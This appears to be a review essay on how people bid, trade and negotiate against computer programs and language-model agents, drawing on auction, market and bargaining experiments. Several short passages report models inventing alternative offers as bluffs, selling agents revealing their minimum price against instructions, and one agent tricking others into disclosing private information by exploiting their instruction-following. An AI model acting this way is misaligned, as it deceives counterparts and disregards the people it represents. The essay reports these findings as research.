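Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, credit Cox, Smith and Walker with the first experiment to use computerised bidders in a first-price auction, in 1987. *The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions, Overall Arousal and Bidding* (Teubner, Adam and Riordan, 2015) shows how people bid when they know little about such programs. Each of its 120 participants in Karlsruhe took part in 30 auctions. Every auction had three bidders, and each valued the object at a random whole number from 11 to 110 that only they knew.

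Of the participants, 72 bid against one another. A week later, the other 48 bid against programs that replayed the first group's bids. The correct belief was therefore that the programs bid just like people, but the instructions said only that they followed a strategy unknown to the participants and bid without seeing anyone else's bid. After each auction, participants learned whether they had won and what they had earned, but not what their rivals had bid.

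People were calmer against the programs. In auctions where they valued the object at 60 or more, their heart rate just before bidding was 1.8% above its resting level, compared with 3.9% against other people. Their skin also reacted less strongly when they learned the result.

Teubner and colleagues also report that people bid less against computers, but the evidence is weak. Average bids differed by only about half a unit, which could easily be due to chance. A gap of 3.1 units appears only in a statistical model that includes arousal, and it applies to a bidder whose heart rate hasn't risen. The two estimates are hard to reconcile because each extra percentage point of arousal went with a bid only 0.11 units lower, so the measured differences in heart rate could explain less than half a unit of the difference between them.

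Both groups bid high. For a bidder with a value of 80 who is indifferent to risk, the Nash equilibrium bid is 10 + (2/3) × 70, or about 57. The paper's estimates imply that people in both groups bid about 69. Against rivals who bid this way, the best bid would have been roughly 61, and bidding 69 gave up about 1 unit (about 6 cents) of an expected profit of 6. A bidder who dislikes risk might gladly accept that loss for a better chance of winning. If bidding high was an error, it didn't come from misjudging computers, because people bid just as high against one another.

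A bidding war also can't develop in a sealed-bid auction. In Ferraz and Houf's live auction, where one could, mentioning a possible human opponent raised prices. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Social Competition and Time Pressure Drive up Prices in Online Auctions* (2015) similarly reports that people tend to raise their bids when they sense real competitors. Replacing human rivals with computers may therefore matter more in auctions where bids can escalate.

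### Overpaying when there is no seller to misjudge

In the takeover game, a buyer makes one offer for a company. Its value to the current owner, *v*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the owner knows it. The company would be worth 1.5*v* to the buyer, so a sale always creates value. The owner sells if the offer is at least *v*.

Every positive offer up to 100 still loses money on average:

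- The owner accepts an offer of *b* with probability *b*/100.
- If the owner accepts, *v* must lie between 0 and *b*, so it averages *b*/2.
- The company is then worth 1.5 × *b*/2 = 0.75*b* to the buyer, who has paid *b* and so loses *b*/4.

The average loss is (*b*/100) × (*b*/4) = *b*²/400. An offer of 60 loses 9, and the best offer is zero.

Buyers in earlier experiments typically offered between 50 and 75. Many reasoned that the company was worth 50 to the owner on average and therefore 75 to them, so an offer in between would benefit both sides. They overlooked that an owner who accepts 65 has a company worth at most 65 to the owner. This is the winner's curse, in which people overpay because they ignore that winning suggests the item is worth less than they assumed.

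One explanation is that buyers misunderstand the seller. In Eyster and Rabin's cursed equilibrium model, players correctly predict how often others will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A fully "cursed" buyer knows that the owner accepts *b* with probability *b*/100, but thinks the company is worth 75 on average whether or not the owner accepts. This buyer maximises (*b*/100) · (75 − *b*) and offers 37.5.

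Charness and Levin tested this explanation by removing the seller, so that participants had no opponent to misjudge. Participants in California saw 100 cards on a screen, numbered 0 to 99. The computer turned the cards over and shuffled them, and each participant made a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the number on the card, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times the number. The instructions never mentioned a seller.

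People still bid too much. Average bids ranged from 29 to 39 across session types, close to what the cursed buyer would offer. Between 60% and 92% of bids were above zero, and people improved little over 30 rounds.

Participants may have bid above zero because they found it dull to bid zero every time. Charness and Levin tested this by renumbering the cards 20 to 119, so that the best bid was 40 and earned a small profit on average. More than 80% of bids were above 40, and the average bid was 63 under one set of instructions and 68 under another.

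Another possibility was that the calculation was too hard. In a simpler version, half the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. Bids between 0 and 99 win only worthless cards, so the only sensible bids are 0 and 99. A bid of 99 is equally likely to gain 49.5 or lose 99, for an average loss of about 25. People mostly avoided the bids in between, but only 30% to 59% of bids were zero.

A taste for gambling doesn't seem to explain these bids. When Charness and Levin offered other people the same choices as plain lotteries, 39 of 46 picked the one equivalent to bidding zero. Most people turn the gamble down when they can see its odds, but they have difficulty working out, before they bid, what winning would imply about the card.

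A buyer who overpays a better-informed AI seller may therefore be making a mistake they would also make with a pack of cards. However, bids on cards were lower than the offers of 50 to 75 in earlier experiments with sellers. Charness and Levin didn't run their own version with a human seller, so they can't say whether a human seller makes the error worse.

### Bidding against a copy of oneself

Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, raised that objection and pointed out that the takeover game isn't an auction. They designed an auction in which people bid first against one another and then against a program whose strategy the bidders knew.

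Two bidders each receive a private signal from 0 to 10, and the object is worth the higher of the two signals to both of them. The higher bidder wins and pays the other player's bid. Bidding below one's signal never helps, because it doesn't lower the price and may lose the object when it would have sold for less than it is worth. If the rival never bids below their signal either, bidding above one's own can't help. It changes the result only when the rival's bid lies between one's signal and one's bid, and the winner then pays at least what the object is worth. Bidding exactly one's signal is the only symmetric Nash equilibrium.

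In the first part, the 134 participants bid once for each of the 11 possible signals and received no feedback. In the second part, each participant faced a computer that drew a random signal and repeated the participant's own bid for that signal. Anyone who had bid too high now had a rival that did the same. If a player bids 6 with a signal of 3 and the computer bids 5 with a signal of 2, the player wins and pays 5 for an object worth 3.

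People who overbid because they misjudged others should have lowered their bids against a copy of their own earlier bidding. In the first part, 62 participants bid above their signal, though no higher than 10, in at least six of the 11 auctions. Against the copy, only 13 switched to mostly bidding their signal or less, while 38 kept overbidding as before. Even in a version that showed participants their earlier bids on screen, 10 of the 18 overbidders continued. In the main version, those who continued gave up an average of 5.62 units, or $2.81, by not choosing the best reply to their past bids.

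Ivanov and colleagues concluded that these results cast serious doubt on the idea that wrong beliefs cause the winner's curse. Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A comment on "Can relaxation of beliefs rationalize the winner's curse?"*, replied that this conclusion rests on a misuse of theoretical arguments and that some of the results are compatible with belief-based explanations.

Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, made a different objection. Overbidding can be a very cheap mistake in this auction. If the rival bids exactly their signal, the winner never pays more than the object is worth, so every bid at or above one's own signal earns the same on average. People who choose somewhat carelessly will therefore overbid often. Their model, known as quantal response, gives each bid *b* at signal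 *s* the probability

P(*b* | *s*) = exp(*λU*(*b* | *s*)) / Σ<sub>*a*</sub> exp(*λU*(*a* | *s*)),

where *U* is the bid's expected payoff and the sum covers all possible bids. At *λ* = 0, people bid at random, and as *λ* rises they choose the more profitable bids more reliably.

Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found that typical bids barely changed when people bid against their own copy. They fitted the model to the first part, and it correctly predicted that bids would change only slightly in the second. The model fitted better when it combined careless choice with wrong beliefs.

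Wrong beliefs may therefore be part of the explanation, but participants in the second part knew how the program chose its bids, so their error would lie in failing to use that knowledge. Carelessness is also a less convincing explanation for the persistent overbidders, because their copies overbid too, so overbidding could lose them money. Koch and Penczynski, who also used computerised opponents, concluded that difficulty in reasoning about future events matters at least as much as difficulty in forming beliefs. If so, rivals may still overpay even when a firm explains exactly how its bidding program works.

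### Traders who expect algorithms

In a standard experimental asset market, traders buy and sell shares that pay a random dividend each round and are worthless at the end. Everyone can work out a share's true value, which is the average dividend multiplied by the number of rounds left. Prices still tend to climb far above that value and crash near the end. In an experiment by Akiyama and colleagues, knowing that all the other traders were programs following an equilibrium strategy reduced this mispricing.

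In *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015) asked whether merely expecting an algorithm has a similar effect. They ran six-trader markets in Jena, Germany, with 216 men. A share paid an average of 24 units per round for 15 rounds, so its expected value started at 360 and fell by 24 after each round.

To give the traders a similar idea of the algorithm, the researchers first asked a separate group how they thought an algorithm would trade. They made a word cloud from the most common words, showed it to all the traders, and said that the algorithm followed it. They then told some traders that their market contained only people, and others that it might contain an algorithm. Half of the second group were in fact trading only with people, so comparing them with the first group isolates the effect of thinking an algorithm might be present. Another participant would receive anything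 the algorithm earned, which made traders less likely to treat it differently because nobody benefited from its earnings.

Prices stayed closer to the true value when traders thought an algorithm might be present. In the statistical model, the odds were 20,000 to 1 in favor of this expectation reducing mispricing, though there were only 12 markets of each kind. The version published in 2018 also reports clearly smaller bubbles. Most traders weren't convinced that there was an algorithm. After two markets, only 13 of the 72 who had been left unsure when no algorithm was present guessed that one had been active.

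Farjam and Kirchkamp can't say why the expectation mattered. Traders may have thought that an algorithm would trade more rationally, leaving them less chance of selling an overpriced share to someone else. In support of this, they cite an experiment by Cheung and colleagues in which bubbles shrank when traders were reminded that everyone else had answered the same questions about how the market works. But expecting algorithms may also have made traders less excited, as it did the bidders in Karlsruhe, and other studies have found larger bubbles among excited traders.

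The traders' false belief that an algorithm was present did not reduce their total earnings. The total cash and dividends in such a market are the same whatever the prices, so a bubble only moves money from people who buy at high prices to people who sell to them. An individual trader could lose money by selling too early because they expected an algorithm to keep prices down, while a trader who avoided buying at the peak because of the same belief would gain.

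The effect may not be general. Leal and Hanaki, and later Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat, found that announcing that robots might be present did not change the quality of prices. In the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, traders could start, stop and replace their own robots while also trading by hand. Bubbles were as large and frequent as in markets without robots, and early trading also had sudden crashes and price surges that did not occur when everyone traded by hand.

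### Setting prices for computer buyers and rivals

Sellers can misjudge algorithms too. In the market experiments that March reviews, sellers posted prices and buyers decided whether to buy. Experimenters often replaced the buyers with programs that buy at any price below what the good is worth to them. Human buyers sometimes refuse a high price even when they would gain from buying, which discourages sellers from charging so much.

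A seller who expects a program to resist high prices as people do will charge too little. Suppose a good has only one seller, and the buyer is a program that will pay anything below £10. If the seller expects it to refuse anything above £7, as a stubborn human might, they will charge £7 and give up almost £3 on each sale. The opposite error is to charge people £9.99 because a program would pay it. Expectations about buyers can also affect how sellers compete. In experiments, aggressive advertising hardly affected prices when the buyers were programs, but caused large departures from the equilibrium when they were people.

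A seller whose rival is an algorithm has to judge whether it will help keep prices high or undercut. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple model of this situation, in which cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting. The learning algorithms that Kasberger and colleagues studied tended to cooperate less than people. A seller who expects as much cooperation from an algorithm as from a human rival could therefore lose customers before noticing the mistake.

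Traders who expect to outwit an algorithm can also be wrong. March cites experiments from 2001 and 2011 in which sophisticated trading programs earned more than people in double auctions, where buyers and sellers can both propose prices at any time. Those programs were built for trading and predate today's language models, so the results don't show how well people would do against a language model in the same market.

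## Negotiating in words with language models

Unlike a trading program that only posts a price, a language model can defend its price, mention another interested buyer or ask what the other side can afford. The person bargaining with it has to decide how much of what it says to believe. Most experiments on such negotiations have language models on both sides. They show how the models bargain, which is needed to judge whether people's expectations of them are wrong, but they don't measure those expectations.

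### Selling a house

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared people with four small OpenAI models in the sale of a house. The buyer and seller both knew the asking price, $240,000, and what similar houses had recently sold for. Each also had a private reservation price, the worst price at which they would still accept a deal. This was $235,000 for the buyer and $225,000 for the seller. Any price in between benefits both, and their gains always add up to $10,000:

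buyer's gain = $235,000 − price

seller's gain = price − $225,000

The human results came from an earlier experiment by Heddaya and colleagues. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times.

| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $6,500 | $3,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $8,700 | $1,300 |
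| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

A price of $225,000 is only about 2% below $230,000, but it wipes out the seller's entire gain.

Shah and colleagues report that the buyers of all four models anchored at $225,000. This figure comes from a curve fitted to all of a negotiator's offers, so it is closer to the level around which the offers centered than to an opening offer, which is how they describe it. On the same measure, human buyers anchored at $230,500 and human sellers at $229,500, and a buyer would hardly open by offering more than the seller was asking. Oddly, the model buyers' anchor was also exactly the seller's minimum, which they were not supposed to know. The sellers may have given it away, since the selling agents of several models often revealed their minimum early on, against their instructions.

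The curves also show that human buyers made most of their concessions in a burst lasting about a third of the negotiation, while GPT-4.1-mini buyers spread theirs over nearly all of it. Someone who expects a model to hold firm and then concede in a burst, as people do, could misread it.

In a second set of negotiations, the researchers varied the alternatives and time pressure facing one or both sides. Who had the advantage made little difference to the models' prices. GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six versions. Rewriting the prompt raised GPT-4.1-nano's median by $6,500 to $235,000 in most versions, which gave the seller all the gains from the deal even when the buyer was in the stronger position.

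A human buyer who agreed to $230,000 in the original version, expecting GPT-4o-mini to hold out for an even split, would have paid $5,000 too much. This assumes the model sells to people on the same terms it gives its own copies, which the experiment didn't test.

### Models that nearly always agree

Language models seem to reach agreement more readily than people. In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu had models negotiate prices and quantities as suppliers and retailers, and compared them with people in an earlier experiment. The models bargained much as people do but were more inclined to agree. This raised total profit, though it may also have made the split less equal. In *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to a short-sighted view that "any agreement is better than no agreement". They suggest this may come from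 training that rewards models for positive, cooperative answers.

Some language models accept deals that leave one side worse off than no deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer had private information about demand, and the two sides agreed on a quantity and a payment 98.9% of the time. The weakest of the nine models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

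Models that usually reach agreement can still take several rounds to do so. Liang and Xu's models took 2.98 rounds on average, while the game's equilibrium takes 1.25. They lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gains to the delay, depending on how patient they were. The strongest models took the longest, at 3.25 rounds, but found better contracts, which achieved 98.9% of the possible gains before losses from delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest.

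A high rate of agreement also doesn't show which side gives way. When models from the same company negotiated with each other, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI's models favored the seller here, although they had favored the buyer in the original house sale. *TERMS-Bench*, a test of 13 models, also found that the leading models nearly always reached a deal but differed in how much of the gains they won.

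A model's general ability is a poor guide to how hard it will bargain. Within one family, the stronger model did better. A GPT-5.2 seller kept 62.1% of the gains against another GPT-5.2 and 64.8% against the weaker GPT-5-mini. But Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to the leading models of the other two companies. (Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better at all, but four small models can't establish that.)

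The agents' instructions mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu set each agent's patience by telling it how much value to assume it would lose with each round of delay. Among the factors they varied deliberately, these settings explained 90% of the variation in who got the gains. Both agents knew the settings, but a person bargaining with a company's model usually doesn't. Even someone who knows the model well may therefore misjudge how long it will hold out.

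### People against model suppliers and buyers

In *Haggling with a bot* (2026), Chen and Huang had human retailers negotiate a wholesale price and a quantity with language models acting as suppliers. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, the results resembled those of negotiations between people in most conditions, except when the retailer bore the inventory risk and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, without conversation. In that case, the models obtained higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the profit.

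Inventory risk is the risk of being left with unsold goods. Suppose a retailer orders 100 units at £6 each to sell at £10, but sells only 50. If the retailer bears the risk, it takes in £500, pays £600 for the whole order and loses £100. If the supplier bears the risk, the retailer pays only for the 50 units sold and makes £200. Raising the wholesale price by £1 would cost the retailer another £100 in the first case but only £50 in the second. Retailers who bear the risk therefore have more reason to resist a high price, yet in the version without conversation they paid more.

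The retailers may have given in too easily, or the models may not have accepted a lower price. Only the first would be a mistake, and the prices alone can't show which happened. Liang and Xu note that Chen and Huang's suppliers bargained stably only when they had outside guidance on the minimum profit to accept. How hard the suppliers bargained therefore depended partly on a number the retailers couldn't see.

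Models don't consistently gain when nobody can talk, either. When Liang and Xu restricted their agents to numerical offers, the share won by GPT-5-mini's buyers rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, but results for two of Google's models shifted in the sellers' favor. In the house sale, removing conversation changed the median prices by no more than $500.

The models were selling in *Haggling with a bot*, but in *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) a chatbot based on ChatGPT did the buying and people acted as suppliers. Business students took part in two of the experiments and professional negotiators in the third. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be either competitive or collaborative.

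Suppliers tended to match the competitive chatbot's insistent, intimidating language, but they still gave it larger discounts and better payment terms than the collaborative one, and those negotiations finished sooner. They trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were more satisfied with the result and were more eager to deal with it again.

Some suppliers may have taken the chatbot's competitive tone as a sign that it had little room to move, and they would have been wrong if it had more. The tone came from a prompt, so it was not evidence of the buyer's limit. The experiments compared two chatbots and had no human buyer, so they can't show whether suppliers would have resisted a tough human buyer any better.

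### Two ways to overpay

A buyer can lose money by mistaking an AI seller's bargaining move for information about what an item is worth, or by failing to notice how readily the AI will lower its price. Suppose an AI asks £260 for a used camera but would accept £190. Similar cameras sell for about £200, and the buyer would pay up to £250.

- One buyer takes £260 as an expert estimate of the market price, averages it with their own estimate of £200, and agrees to pay £230. They pay £40 more than they had to.
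- Another buyer knows that £260 is just an opening move, but thinks the AI won't go below £240, and pays that. They pay £50 more than they had to.

The first buyer would have been safer checking what similar cameras had sold for. That wouldn't help the second, who already knows the market price and can only find out how much the AI will lower its price by making a lower offer.

A buyer may still learn something from an asking price. If the program always sets its asking price 30% above the market price, an asking price of £260 means the market price is £200. The first buyer's mistake is taking the asking price at face value.

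The best evidence for the first error is that consumers' counteroffers stay closer to a price set by an algorithm than to one set by a person, because they think the algorithm is better informed. Shen and Jin (2024), in *Bargaining with algorithms*, found this across five studies of consumers buying from businesses, businesses buying from each other, and consumers buying from other consumers. The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds and weaker when the researchers cast doubt on the AI's accuracy. That last result strengthens the case that people's beliefs about the AI caused the effect.

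That belief may be partly correct, since a retailer's algorithm may well know the market better than its customers do. But knowing the market doesn't give a seller a reason to quote a fair price, and it may even help the seller judge how far above the fair price it can go.

People also seem to overlook that somebody benefits from an AI's poor offer. *Bad News?* (*Journal of Marketing*, 2023) reports that consumers reacted less strongly to a bad offer from an AI than from a person, because they inferred that the AI had no selfish intentions. The AI may have none, but the company that set it up did so to make money.

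A model's claims about its situation can also be false. In the house sale, o4-mini invented an alternative offer or option in 7% of negotiations and GPT-4.1-nano in 5%. People did so in 3%, so a negotiator can also make the mistake of believing a bluff when the opponent is human.

Evidence for the second error is more indirect. The closest evidence comes from the structured bargaining game with GPT-5.4, where students expected agreement to take longer than it did. Language models often concede a lot to one another, but that doesn't show that people fail to expect it.

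A timid counteroffer can be expensive, whichever error causes it. *Optimizing counteroffers* reports that buyers who made more ambitious counteroffers got lower prices but reached a deal less often. Whether the risk is worthwhile depends on how likely the other side is to walk away. With the camera, offering £190 gains the buyer £60 if the AI accepts and nothing if it walks away, while offering £230 gains £20 for certain. The lower offer is better on average unless the AI walks away more than two-thirds of the time.

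Liang and Xu's models failed to agree in only 1.1% of negotiations, so a buyer who feared a breakdown as often as that would be badly mistaken about them. The true risk may be higher with a person on the other side, particularly one who is trying to provoke the model. (*Optimizing counteroffers* also found that late counteroffers got better prices than early ones and led to fewer breakdowns.)

### Does warmth work on people?

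A large competition between AI agents gives some reason to doubt the common belief that there is no point in being polite to AI opponents. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes how Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their colleagues invited people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents then played one another in over 180,000 negotiations. They bargained over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

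Agents with warm, empathetic instructions generally did better than cold or ruthless ones, mainly because the other side was less likely to walk away. Dominant agents tended to get a large share when they reached a deal. One entrant told its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, but other agents often walked away from it, so it did poorly even at winning value for itself. Another entrant told its agent to build rapport as a therapist would, but also to get all the value it could, and that agent was good at both reaching agreement and winning value for itself. The overall winner succeeded because it prepared for each negotiation by working through its goals and the point at which it would walk away.

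The entrants wrote their own instructions, so the warm agents may have done well partly because their creators were better at writing instructions in general. The competition also measured the impression that agents made on their counterparts, which favors friendly agents.

The competition is fairly good evidence that people should be warm toward an AI they negotiate with. The agents that walked away from rude counterparts were AI systems, and they might well have responded the same way if a person had typed the same words. Curhan draws this conclusion too, but adds that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will put up with almost anything.

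The competition provides little evidence on whether an AI's warmth works on people. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, call this an open question with mixed evidence. Even between people, warmth has no consistent effect. Vaccaro and Curhan cite a study by Jeong and colleagues in which communicating warmly led to worse financial results in bargaining over a fixed sum, and another by Kopelman and colleagues in which displays of positive emotion helped negotiators close deals and win concessions.

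People may also discount an AI's friendliness. In a study by Sondern and colleagues, which Fu and colleagues cite, people who imagined negotiating a job contract expected less trust and a less satisfying experience with an AI than with a person. Giving the AI a face didn't remove the difference.

Herold and colleagues' chatbot provides a partial test. Its competitive version got better terms from people, but its collaborative version was better liked. Dominant agents also got larger shares in the competition, so these results suggest that firmness works on people too. They don't show what a chatbot would gain by being both firm and warm, because being competitive isn't the same as being cold.

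Some tactics don't carry over between people and language models. One of the most successful agents in the competition tricked others into revealing private information by exploiting the way language models follow instructions, a trick that a person would probably have seen through. A negotiator who has learned what works on people can therefore misjudge an AI by assuming either that rudeness won't affect it or that it will protect private information as a person would.

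### Negotiation bots in business

Several large companies already use AI to negotiate with suppliers. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, distinguish these systems by how much they can decide without human approval. The simplest systems draft terms and flag risks for a human negotiator. Semi-autonomous systems can adjust prices within set limits, but a person makes the important decisions. Fully autonomous systems complete the negotiation themselves, within limits set by the company. Walmart uses a fully autonomous system to negotiate replenishment terms for low-margin items that it buys often.

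A supplier who doesn't know which kind of system they face can misread its behavior. If the system refuses to go higher, it may be using a tactic, or it may have reached a limit it can't exceed whatever the supplier argues. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement, so a supplier who thinks they have a deal with the AI may not have one yet. Maersk's system also got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, so a supplier who relied on the system's earlier concessions could expect too much later.

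These cases show where such misjudgements could happen, but not how often they do. Revilla and Saenz study the companies that use the systems, but the relevant questions here are what those companies' suppliers believed and how much the suppliers could have earned.

### Who notices a weaker agent?

A person whose agent is worse than the other side's can also lose money and may never find out. Anthropic tested this in its office marketplace in December 2025, where Claude negotiated for 69 employees. Each employee had $100 to spend, and the agents closed deals without checking with them. In two of the four runs, each participant unknowingly had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time.

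The stronger model got better terms on both sides of a sale. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price. Participants also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

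Anthropic then asked participants to rank the results of all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Their ratings of individual deals were also slightly higher with Opus, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. That is plausible, but 28 people are too few to show that nobody noticed, and the 17 to 11 split is in the direction expected if some did. Participants also ranked whole bundles of goods, and someone might reasonably prefer a bundle with a snowboard they wanted to one with better prices.

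People may have noticed Haiku's worse deals even though the average fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. The scale ran from 1, for a deal unfair to one party, to 7, for a deal unfair to the other, with 4 in the middle. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's overpriced purchases would have pulled the average one way and its underpriced sales the other, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

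People may also overestimate how much they can improve an agent's results by telling it to be tough. Some participants asked Claude to bargain hard, and others asked it to be nice to their colleagues. Asking for hard bargaining had no clear effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and little of the $6 difference remained once Anthropic adjusted for this. The higher asking prices may have earned them the extra money, or these sellers may have owned better things.

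In Herold and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, competitive instructions clearly helped. Their chatbot bargained with people, while the agents in Anthropic's market bargained with other copies of Claude. Liang and Xu's agents also faced other models, but instructions about patience made a large difference. Telling an agent what it will lose by delaying may therefore affect its bargaining more than telling it what tone to take.

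## When wrong beliefs last and who gains from them

Someone who buys from the same AI every week sees only how it responds to the offers they make. A false belief about how it would respond to other offers can therefore last for as long as they keep buying.

### Offers that nobody tries

A proposer might offer an AI 4 units out of 10 because they wrongly think it would refuse 1. If they repeat that offer, they lose 3 units every round, but the AI accepts each time, as they expected, so they see nothing that contradicts their belief.

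Fudenberg and Levine (1993) named this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player chooses the best response to what they believe about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but they can be wrong about what would have followed a different move. In a Nash equilibrium, the proposer would have to choose the best response to what the AI would really do, and so would offer 1.

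A proposer who offers 1 to an AI that refuses anything below 4 gets nothing and learns of the mistake at once. Experience therefore tends to correct people who ask for too much, but not people who ask for too little. Similarly, someone who doesn't trust an AI enough to send it any money never sees how much it would have returned.

The proposer could find out by offering 1 once. If the AI accepts, they earn 3 extra units now and in every later round. If it refuses, they lose 6 units once. With *n* rounds left, including this one, and a probability *x* that the AI accepts, the test is worth making if

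3*nx* > 6(1 − *x*), which means *x* > 2/(*n* + 2).

In a single round, a low offer is worth trying only if the proposer thinks the chance that the AI will accept it is above two-thirds. With ten rounds left, a chance above one in six is enough, and with 100 rounds left, about 2% is enough. These thresholds assume that the AI always gives the same answer to the same offer and doesn't punish the proposer later for a low one. So in a long relationship, the mistake should last only if the proposer is almost certain that the AI would refuse, or never thinks of testing it.

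A player can sometimes skip the test by reasoning from what the other side wants. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) built this idea into the theory. A proposer who knows that an AI cares only about points can work out that it should accept an offer of 1 point. Similar reasoning would have backfired with GPT-5.4, which refused offers that a selfish player should accept.

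The students who bargained with GPT-5.4 tested it by lowering their offers as they went along. This was easy because they had ten rounds and got immediate answers. A supplier who negotiates one contract a year gets far fewer chances to test an AI opponent.

### The best explanation within a wrong model

People can also fail to learn from plenty of evidence because the truth isn't among the explanations they consider. For example, the slot-machine players in Devaine and colleagues' experiment kept looking for a fixed pattern in programs that were adapting to them.

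Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, worked out where such players end up. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player does what is best given their belief, and their belief is the one that best fits what they see, out of those they consider possible. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*K*(*θ*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *q*(*y*) · ln(*q*(*y*) / *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y*)),

where *q*(*y*) is how often outcome *y* really occurs and *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y*) is how often it would occur if belief *θ* were true. *K* is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. What players see depends on what they do, so the best-fitting belief does too. If the truth is among the beliefs they consider, the definition covers Nash and self-confirming equilibrium as special cases.

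The success rates from Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment can illustrate this. Suppose half of the problems are easy, and a user gives the AI all of them, assuming that it is better or worse than people by the same number of percentage points on every problem. The belief with the lowest *K* is then that the AI is about 8 points better than people.

| Problems | People solve | AI solves | User believes the AI solves |
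|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 66% | 86% |
| Hard | 23% | 66% | 31% |

The user believes the AI is better than people at both the problems people find easy and the ones they find hard, so the user keeps giving it everything, and 66% of the problems get solved. Giving the easy ones to people would raise that to 72%. Even a user who started with this better policy would abandon it. They would see the AI solve 66% of the hard problems, conclude that it must be nearly perfect on the easy ones, and give it those too.

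The theory's weak point is that the user never questions the assumption. Anyone who counted easy problems separately would notice 66% where they expected 86%. Many participants in the real experiment found the best policy, though about a third of those who saw a chatbot gave it everything. Raux (2024) had predicted both overuse and underuse in his plan for such an experiment, *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*.

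Wrong assumptions are also hard to correct in problems that don't involve AI. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) studied people who ignore how common something is when they judge evidence for it. A 2020 version of the paper describes learning as slow and partial over 200 rounds of feedback. People improved more when the task was designed so that they couldn't start with this mistake. The researchers think a wrong model makes people confident in their first answer, so they pay less attention to the feedback.

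### Choosing partners without knowing which are AI

In a 2025 experiment, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues measured false beliefs of this kind in a game played for points (*Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*). In each round, a selector had 10 points and met two candidates. The selector could keep the points or send them to one candidate, who then received 30. Each candidate decided how many of the 30 to return if chosen. Before choosing, the selector could ask each candidate a question.

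In some groups, half of the candidates were versions of GPT-4o with different personas, and nobody told the participants. These bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for human candidates. The bots could also be recognized by their messages, which were two and a half times as long as people's. Yet when selectors sent their points to someone, they chose a human 53% of the time.

Lack of feedback can't explain this, because after each round selectors saw how much both candidates had decided to return. They predicted that the bots would return 13.7 points, over 5 points less than the bots actually returned. Their predictions for humans were roughly right in the first round, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from humans who returned 9.7. They seem to have used a single estimate for everyone, and it was close to the best-fitting one, the average of about 15 points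 for all candidates.

### When the AI changes

A lesson about one AI may not apply to its replacement. The ChatGPT of January 2023 always cooperated in one prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-4o, released the following year, hardly ever cooperated in another. The two experiments had different payoffs and instructions, but a person who has learned to expect cooperation from "ChatGPT" may not notice such differences. This may be another reason regular users of AI were no better than others at predicting GPT-4o's choices.

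Replacement also makes testing less worthwhile. If a new model takes over after every four deals, the proposer considering an offer of 1 can use what they learn for at most four rounds. Testing the offer is then worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above a third, rather than above 2%.

Proposers are also more likely to notice when an AI's demands rise than when they fall. A proposer who always offers 4 will find out if a new model rejects anything below 5, but not if a later model would accept 2. Over several replacements, a cautious proposer's offers could rise to meet the demands of the most demanding model they have faced and stay there.

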